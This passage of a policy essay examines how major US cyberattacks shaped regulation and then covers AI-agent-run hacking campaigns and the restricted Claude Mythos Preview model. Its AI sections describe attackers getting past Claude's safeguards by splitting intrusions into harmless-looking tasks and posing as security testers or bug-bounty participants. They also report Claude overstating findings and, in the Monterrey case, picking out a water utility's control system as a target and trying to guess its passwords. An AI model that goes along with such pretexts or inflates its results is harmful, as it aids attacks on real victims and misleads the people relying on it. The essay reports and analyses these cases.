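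Even government agencies do not always comply with binding rules. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, October 2026) reported that, according to auditors, federal agencies had not taken required steps to secure operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Hackers had attacked such systems in the water sector that summer.

### Why these attacks produced so much

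The fuel queues clearly helped bring about binding rules in 19 days. NotPetya did far more financial damage, but Colonial's shutdown affected millions of voters, who wanted to know what their government was doing. A theft of the company's customer records would probably not have led to binding rules so quickly.

SolarWinds complicates that explanation, since it shaped the executive order and the review board without any visible disruption. This is plausibly because the victims included the people who make policy. Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security did not need news coverage to be persuaded, because the hackers had been in their own departments' systems. A warning can evidently work without the public feeling its effects if people who already have the power to act feel them. The order mainly bound the agencies and their suppliers, and the officials' power did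 not extend much further.

Legal authority explains much of the difference in speed. TSA could act alone and had binding rules in under three weeks. The White House could act alone on federal purchasing and took about five months from FireEye's discovery. CIRCIA needed Congress and then a full rulemaking, and still had not taken effect more than four and a half years after becoming law. The number of organizations covered also mattered, since 316,000 organizations would have been harder to regulate than 100 pipelines even with an emergency power.

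The ready-made proposals fit Kingdon's account well. The energy commissioners had argued for mandatory pipeline rules, a commission had recommended a reporting law, and the White House had already drafted an order when the pipeline closed. An administration willing to regulate had also just taken office. If the Colonial attack had happened in 2018, TSA would have had the same emergency power, but it is much less certain that the agency would have used it, because the administration at the time preferred to cut regulation.

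Most of the measures that followed put duties on the organizations that hackers attack. The main exception required software vendors to vouch for how they develop their products, and it is the closest of these measures to a rule on AI developers. It took three years to reach vendors and was a government-wide requirement for less than two. The pipeline directives began as one-year emergency orders, which TSA kept renewing. Advocates of AI limits who hope to move as quickly as the government did in May 2021 would need an agency that can already give orders to AI developers. Even then, the precedent for keeping duties on the makers of a technology is poor.

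## Salt Typhoon and Change Healthcare in 2024

Two major attacks on the United States became public in 2024. Chinese hackers got into the networks of the largest American phone companies, and criminals shut down a company that handles a large share of the country's medical claims. Regulators tried to impose new security duties after both attacks, but none was in force by December 2026. The two cases suggest that a severe attack does not always lead to binding rules within months, despite the impression that SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline could leave.

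### Spies in the phone networks

In September 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American telecom carriers. The hackers copied records of who had called whom and when for a very large number of people, many of them around Washington. They targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office. American officials believed that the hackers had captured the actual calls or texts of fewer than 100 people. The group also copied information from the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, which China could have used to learn whom the FBI was watching.

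The number of Salt Typhoon victims depends on which organizations are counted. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, counted at least eight American communications companies in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the number at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. By August 2025, investigators had linked the campaign to at least 200 American organizations of all kinds and to victims in 80 countries.

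The hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC. At least one carrier, T-Mobile, largely avoided a wide breach, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Its staff spent months looking for suspicious activity, and in 2024 its security chief and three colleagues cut a cable at a data center to disconnect a machine the hackers were using.

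In June 2022, a report that CISA had commissioned warned it of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hack. That seems doubtful, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness covered in the report, an old system called SS7, for early scouting but not to get in. Congress also did not impose standards in the two years after the hack became public, when it had much more reason to.

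### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to be able to tap calls for the police and to prevent taps without legal authority. On January 15, 2025, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that CALEA already requires carriers to protect their networks against all unauthorized interception, including by foreign spies. The FCC wrote that carriers would be unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Failing to fix known flaws would also appear to break the law.

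The ruling took effect at once. Alongside it, the FCC proposed rules that would have made a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite providers, write and follow plans for managing cyber risks.

In February 2025, three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. By then Brendan Carr, who had dissented from the ruling, was the FCC's chairman. On November 20, 2025, the commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind both the ruling and the proposed rules.

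The new majority argued that the old one had stretched CALEA too far. The law covers interceptions "within its switching premises", meaning where a carrier routes calls, while the ruling covered the carrier's entire network. Courts have also read "interception" to mean capturing a message as it travels, which leaves out stored records. The majority also thought the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules adopted after public comment, and the old commission had not followed that process. The old commission had covered the entire network because a hacker who enters through an office computer can reach the wiretap system from there.

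The majority also thought the ruling would not improve security much. It gave carriers no guidance on which flaws to repair first, and it applied equally to large and small companies, whatever risks they faced. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations called the requirements counterproductive and said carriers needed the agility to respond to changing threats.

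One argument for voluntary cooperation is that carriers have a reason to share less information if they expect to be fined. Carriers said that working with the government had let some of them report signs of the intrusion quickly, so that federal agencies could help other carriers remove the hackers. According to the FCC, carriers had agreed by late 2025 to install updates faster, tighten access to their systems, search harder for intruders and share more information about threats.

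It is unclear how much of this came from cooperation. The carriers made these commitments during the ten months when the ruling was in force, so they may have acted because of the hack, because of the ruling or in the hope of getting it withdrawn. The FCC also relied heavily on the carriers' own account that some of them had taken various steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". AT&T and Verizon had still not provided the evidence that a senior senator requested in June to show that the hackers were gone. The objection that mandates go out of date is weak here too, because fixing known flaws was already good advice at the time of the Morris worm.

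Anna Gomez, the only commissioner to vote against the reversal, argued in her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), that carriers had been free to cooperate before Salt Typhoon and the hackers got in anyway. She added that without a standard, nobody will be able to tell after the next breach which safeguards a carrier should have had. The majority had also praised the FCC's own rules requiring cybersecurity plans from undersea cable operators, which Gomez took as an admission that requirements are sometimes necessary.

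Mandates can also fail if nobody checks that they are followed. A House investigation found in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

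In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a group of companies, experts and officials that would write best practices for carriers. Carriers could choose whether to follow them and whether to seek a new certification from outside assessors. Cruz argued that rigid federal mandates "quickly become outdated" (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would have 18 months to finish, so even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the practices might not have been ready until March 2028, three and a half years after the Salt Typhoon hack became public.

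### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of the insurance and health-care company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies they pay. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year, involving roughly one in three American patient records.

On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter Change's network through a remote-access portal. As at Colonial Pipeline, the portal did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later, the criminals locked Change's systems with ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers to stop the attack from spreading. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but another group later said it had the data and demanded more money.

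UnitedHealth's estimate of how many people had their data exposed rose from 100 million in October 2024 to 190 million in January 2025, and then to about 192.7 million. That is more than half the US population, and it made this the largest health-care data breach in US history.

The attack hurt hospitals immediately because they could not bill insurers. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 94% reported financial harm. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The survey also found that 74% of hospitals saw a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. Some pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, so people had to pay the full price or wait for their medicine. The association lobbies for hospitals and was asking for financial help at the time, but few people disputed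 that the disruption was serious.

Emergency funding kept most providers open. UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion without interest, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid more than $3 billion in advance. This probably also made the crisis less visible, because a hospital borrowing to pay its nurses gets less news coverage than an empty gas station.

### The health-data rule that keeps moving back

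The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets security requirements for health data under HIPAA, a 1996 law. HHS published its Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. It had announced in December 2023 that it planned an update, so the Change attack gave new urgency to an existing plan, as Kingdon would have predicted. HHS still took ten months after the attack to issue its proposal, on December 27, 2024.

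Organizations can currently decide for themselves whether encrypting patients' data is "reasonable and appropriate." The proposal would make encryption mandatory in most cases and require a second proof of identity at login and yearly tests of organizations' defenses. Organizations would also need to be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours of an incident, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*. The login requirement would have addressed the weakness that let the criminals into Change. The recovery requirement would have mattered too, since some of Change's services were down for weeks.

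HHS based its case on more than one attack. In *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, it reported that the number of people affected by large breaches had risen by 1,002% between 2018 and 2023. Plenty of voluntary guidance already existed, but HHS wrote in the proposal itself, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), that this was not enough to improve compliance. It also warned that criminals were using generative AI to trick health workers more effectively. Manatt's *Your IT Security Budget May Need to Increase* explains that a court decision had made the existing rule harder to enforce by interpreting it to require only that an organization adopt a safeguard, whether or not it works well.

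HHS estimated that the proposed rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, an average of $6.6 billion a year. It argued that the rule could pay for itself by cutting the cost of breaches by 7% to 16%, though experts quoted by OR Manager (2025) were skeptical. To break even, breaches would have to cost about $95 billion a year if the rule cut those costs by 7%, or about $40 billion if it cut them by 16%. UnitedHealth estimated that the Change attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, which excludes most of what providers and patients lost.

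Health-care providers objected to the cost and the short deadline, generally six months. In December 2025, more than 100 health organizations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, saying they supported updated standards but wanted to develop them with the government. Many had been victims of the Change attack. They could reasonably ask why a breach at a contractor should leave every hospital with a large bill, although the proposal would also have applied to companies like Change.

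In a narrower complaint from makers of health-record software, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) pointed out that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without saying which ones. Companies cannot be sure what the rule requires unless regulators name a standard, but a rule that names one may go out of date.

HHS has not withdrawn the proposal. It has moved its target date for finishing the rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule under "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects HHS to keep only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Troutman Pepper Locke also considers a substantially revised rule the most likely outcome in *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026).

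Despite the delay, HHS is still making health-data rules. In November 2026 it finished a separate rule on patients' access to their records and data sharing between providers, nearly six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). The first Trump administration proposed that rule, it stalled under Biden, and the second Trump administration revived it. The security rule could be revived the same way, but at that pace it would not be ready until late 2030.

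### What stopped each measure

The change of administration in January 2025 interrupted all of these efforts. The FCC had issued its ruling five days earlier, and HHS had published its proposal two weeks before President Trump froze pending regulations. The new administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board before it could finish its inquiry into Salt Typhoon. If the Democrats had kept the White House, the inquiry would probably have continued, and the FCC's ruling would probably have stood unless a court overturned it. The HHS proposal would still have faced nearly 5,000 public comments and a first-year cost of $9 billion, so cost and organized opposition explain more of its delay.

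The FCC's ruling rested on weak legal authority, but that does not explain why the FCC replaced it with nothing binding. Gomez had proposed that both parties write a new rule together, with public comment, which would have addressed the procedural complaint. The majority declined. It preferred cooperation on policy grounds and called that preference a separate and sufficient reason to rescind the ruling.

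Low visibility probably hurt the telecom measures most. Phones kept working throughout the Salt Typhoon campaign, and most customers could not tell whether China had their call records. Some cyber officials worry that public apathy has slowed new telecom rules, according to Starks. The Change attack disrupted people's lives, but most patients had never heard of the company, and letters about the stolen data did not start to arrive until that summer. After WannaCry, England's hospitals received public money to improve their security, whereas HHS was asking American providers to pay for most improvements themselves.

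Salt Typhoon also counts against the idea that attacks on powerful victims lead to new rules, which seemed to fit SolarWinds. The hackers targeted Donald Trump's phone before he returned to office, yet the FCC withdrew the carriers' new duties under his administration. The FCC still treated Salt Typhoon as a serious threat from China, and in 2025 it acted against Chinese-controlled testing labs and equipment.

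## Attacks that people ran with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has shown that Salt Typhoon's hackers used AI to get into the phone networks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that another group of suspected Chinese state hackers had used its model, Claude, to carry out most of an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into "a handful" of them. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it and banned the hackers' accounts as it found them.

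### How the hackers divided the work

The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands as well as write them. They built a program around it that split each intrusion into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the hackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses.

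| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked each organization |
| Searching for weaknesses | Mapped several organizations' systems at once | Gave general directions |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
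| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. If the longer reviews followed the longer work sessions, the operator accounted for 3 to 4% of the total time. But people chose every target and approved every major escalation, so their share would be much larger if measured by decisions.

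Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check all of its results, and Anthropic considered this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the hackers' machines, that other defenders could have looked for in their own networks, so outsiders could not check its account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that hackers could get such reliable work out of models that often gave everyone else refusals or misleading answers. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, thought the hackers had invented nothing new. They had mostly used ordinary open-source tools, and skeptics compared Claude to older hacking toolkits that had saved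 attackers time without greatly changing what they could do.

Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which at first claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said that the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate that an ordinary script could match.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Claude sound powerful, but little reason to invent its admission that hackers had fooled its safeguards. If "a handful" means five, the hackers got into about one target in six. That low success rate is harder to interpret because nobody knows how human spies would have done against the same organizations.

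Later evidence makes the basic claim easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes the technical indicators that the earlier report lacked. One of its cases overlaps with an outside investigation by Microsoft, which in July had described the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users. None of this confirms the 80 to 90% estimate for the 2025 campaign.

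### The reaction in Washington

Almost immediately after the disclosure, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote on X that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people thought unless regulating it became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models itself, so both it and the company that disclosed the incident had something to gain from their interpretations.

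The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify, and Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared at its hearing on December 17. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director with questions about the attack. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarized the disclosure.

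No federal rule on AI developers can be traced to the campaign. California had adopted its law on frontier developers in September 2025, six weeks before the disclosure. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, but the legislature had passed it in June. But on December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In its report, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that hackers can misuse at this scale. It answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude to analyze the evidence. Anthropic advised security teams to try using AI to find flaws and respond to incidents, and called for more investment in safeguards.

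The argument is partly reasonable, because if Anthropic alone had withdrawn Claude, the hackers could have switched to another company's model, while defenders who relied on Claude would have lost it. But this supports giving the model to defenders more than it supports selling it to everyone. The argument also assumes that defenders will adopt AI about as fast as attackers do, which is doubtful for a small town's water department.

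Most of the changes after the disclosure were inside Anthropic, which improved the programs that detect misuse and started work on earlier warnings of autonomous attacks.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In late December 2025, someone began using Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported in February that the attacker had written prompts in Spanish telling Claude to act as an elite hacker. The stolen data included tax and voter information. This time an outside firm, the Israeli startup Gambit Security, revealed the AI's role.

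VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes the full technical report that Gambit published on April 10, after a delay to give the victims time to respond. The campaign hit nine government organizations, lasted until mid-February and took hundreds of millions of citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, which means many people must appear in the data more than once.

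The attacker also used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that was no longer among the company's best, so a limit on training new frontier models would not have prevented its use. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reported that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands and that the attacker had first posed as a participant in a bug bounty program, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The Chinese group had used a similar excuse.

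Investigators identified the AI models used but not the people responsible. SC Media blamed a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* described a small group.

In January the campaign reached the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, one of Mexico's largest cities. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to assess the danger to the utility's equipment. Without being told to look for industrial controls, the AI identified a system for monitoring and controlling equipment as a valuable target, recommended guessing passwords for it, and tried to do so. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the guesses failed.

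A person had aimed the AI at the utility, unlike in the Hugging Face breach six months later, but that person may have known nothing about water treatment. If the guesses had worked, someone looking for data could have ended up with access to a city's pumps. Some respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey had a similar worry about less skilled attackers causing damage by accident.

### Bigger thefts by ordinary criminals

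By September 2026, Anthropic had found the Chinese group's way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone activists. Anthropic had also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded from those accounts that skill at coordinating AI agents had become a better way to tell dangerous attackers from minor ones than technical skill.

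Thefts by people linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group, did more measurable damage than the 2025 espionage campaign. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to press for a ransom. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of breaking into a software company, taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and copying login tokens (digital passes that can replace a password) for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.

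A hacker whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected his malware. If one had, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders have long relied on detection to make attackers start again, so agents that can rewrite malware with little effort take away part of the defenders' advantage. He targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency.

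CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* emphasized how little skill some of these attackers needed. One French-speaking activist, working alone, took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of the records listed people's political opinions. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, but it can only report what it detected.

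For the victims' customers, these were data breaches like many before them. They fit Jen Easterly's forecast of a "quiet evolution of familiar tactics", and none was a sudden, shared public experience like the fuel queues of 2021.

### The attacks on Minnesota's water

The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 came closer to such a moment. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a water operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town asked residents to save water and used a backup tank until workers got the pump running by hand a couple of hours later. The attack hit over 30 Minnesota water systems, and the FBI confirmed similar ones in at least seven states, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told people to boil their water. Rob Lee, chief executive of the cybersecurity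 firm Dragos, could not recall another attack that had disrupted operations at so many targets at once.

CISA later counted more than 100 internet-connected water and wastewater systems targeted that month, but there was no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water (eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). Officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States, but the U.S. government had not formally blamed anyone by mid-August.

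Whether the attackers used AI is unconfirmed, and they may not have needed it. According to an FBI and EPA advisory of July 30, described in American University's *How hackers attack municipal water systems and why utilities are vulnerable*, they reached Rockwell Automation controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, that were connected directly to the internet. Some of the devices they targeted still had the manufacturer's default password. Either AI or an ordinary script could have helped them find and attack many devices in a few days.

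On August 19, three weeks after the outages, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to write attack programs for another make of industrial controller and disguising the programs as monitoring tools. The agencies thought the attackers were studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. They named no attacker and drew no connection to Minnesota, although they noted that controllers from makers other than Siemens were also being targeted. The evidence does not show that AI was used to attack Minnesota's water systems.

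People blamed many parties for the attacks, but not AI developers. *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota* (Casey, 2026) reported that President Trump blamed Minnesota. A California emergency office pointed to federal cuts in cybersecurity staff. McLaughlin quoted no official or expert who attributed the attacks to AI.

The proposed remedies all aimed to make utilities harder to attack. Jones (2026) reported growing support for minimum security standards and more money for utilities in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. SEJ's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Threaten Water Sector, Experts Say* described a House hearing where experts warned that AI was making attacks on water systems easier, and lawmakers considered more funding or stronger powers for the EPA.

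The EPA had tried to use its existing powers in 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity during their inspections of water systems. Three states sued with the support of water industry groups, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The next month, hackers linked to Iran broke into a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Lee doubts that another attack will change things unless senior officials are willing to ask voters to pay for better equipment.

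### How anyone learns that AI was involved

The public learned of AI's role in the 2025 espionage campaign because Anthropic examined its own records and chose to publish what it found. A victim usually sees only the commands that reach its machines, and these can look the same whether a person, a script or a model wrote them. High speed is a clue, but the Morris worm of 1988 also worked faster than any person could. Gambit got its evidence in the Mexican case by recovering attack records that a more careful attacker might have destroyed.

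An attacker can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. No company then keeps records of the prompts or bans the account. Much of the software used around the model is public too. Anthropic names PentAGI, a free program that reproduces much of what the Chinese group had built. The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, so some attackers will still use closed models and risk discovery. But the Mexican breach suggests that attackers can do a lot of damage without the latest model.

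Criminals also steal the digital keys that companies use for paid access to AI models. An attack run on a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking activist used this method for a month. The provider can still tell that its model was used, but may suspect the wrong customer.

Disclosure by providers is also largely voluntary. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an espionage campaign like the one in 2025 would probably not qualify. The public record therefore depends heavily on which companies look for misuse and are willing to publish what they find. Claude appears in most of the known cases partly because Anthropic reports them, so its frequency there is weak evidence that hackers prefer it. Requiring all providers to report misuse would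 make the record more representative, but would not cover models that attackers run themselves.

Proof that attackers used AI also doesn't establish that they needed it. The Mexican records show how many commands Claude Code ran, but not whether the attacker would have failed without it. Anthropic tries to judge this by estimating how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. Those are sensible things to measure, but measuring them requires guessing what the attackers could have done alone.

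Good evidence can arrive too late to affect whom people blame. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign two months after detecting it, and Gambit published its full report eight weeks after the Mexican breach ended. Few people noticed these delays because the victims had mostly lost data. In Minnesota, people had settled on Iran as the main suspect within days.

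## Claude Mythos Preview: a warning from capability alone

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The announcement did not follow an attack, and most of the evidence that the model was dangerous came from Anthropic's own tests. Yet within ten weeks, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, and the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models.

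### What the tests found

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and another copy later filtered out trivial results.

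A thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, the receiver reports which ranges have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could supply a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated it as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. Each mistake was harmless alone, which helps explain why reviewers had missed the combination.

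The model's skill at writing exploits worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, so the test did not endanger users. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the model's ability to write exploits one of the main reasons for restricting it.

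Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find ways to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is relevant to Halstead and Righetti's point that exploits are the hardest part of building a worm. The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack, so other companies that build better coding models should expect it too.

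In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but that they are worse than Mythos at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting them. There is some outside support for Anthropic's claim, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

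### A head start for defenders

Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated software-testing tools did. But attackers could benefit first if companies release models like Claude Mythos Preview carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a program called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it began expanding the program from about 50 organizations to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In October it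 folded the program into a larger one with three levels of access for security professionals.

### Whether patching kept pace

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. It did not include the total number fixed. Mozilla, whose own engineers can change Firefox, found and fixed 271.

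Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a security project, quoted the figures for May. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, checked the dashboard against Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and published the results in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

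| Software | Date in 2026 | Flaws | Fixed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | By May 22 | 271 found | 271 | Mozilla |
| Partners' own software | May 22 | Over 10,000 serious ones found | No total given | Anthropic |
| Open source | May 22 | 1,596 reported | 97 | Anthropic |
| Open source | Around September | 2,736 in the ledger | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard | Garrity |
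| Open source | November 2 | 5,087 reported | 629 | Anthropic |

Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic reported about 21 open-source flaws a day, and developers fixed about three. The share fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. Anthropic may also miss fixes that developers don't announce. But a flaw counts as fixed as soon as the developer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

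The delay comes mostly from the work people have to do. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a repair. Many maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies could fix their own code more easily, and in three weeks they used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

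Anthropic's figures probably overstate how serious the flaws are. In April, contractors it had hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 62% were. Garrity compared the model's ratings with those the software's maintainers gave the same findings. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The samples differ, but the flaws seem less serious when the reviewers are more independent. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer received five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability.

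The best evidence that hardening sped up comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major software organizations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Large vendors usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so this suggests that they were fixing many more. Epoch AI cautions that some of the rise may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws, which would still be a response to the warning.

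Halstead and Righetti had worried about how slowly users install updates, but most of the open-source flaws still had no update to install after six months. Anthropic was also holding about 28,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and it had not yet reported. The NSA was criticized in 2017 for keeping a stockpile of flaws it could not protect. Anthropic's stockpile would be just as useful to a thief, although Anthropic is trying to get rid of it.

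### The executive order of June 2

Trump began his second term by removing federal constraints on AI. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and attributed the change to models like Mythos that could find security flaws quickly. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic says it began working with officials on the approach behind the order about ten weeks before the end of June, which would be roughly two weeks after it announced the model.

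Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The White House then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, and Trump signed the order privately on June 2.

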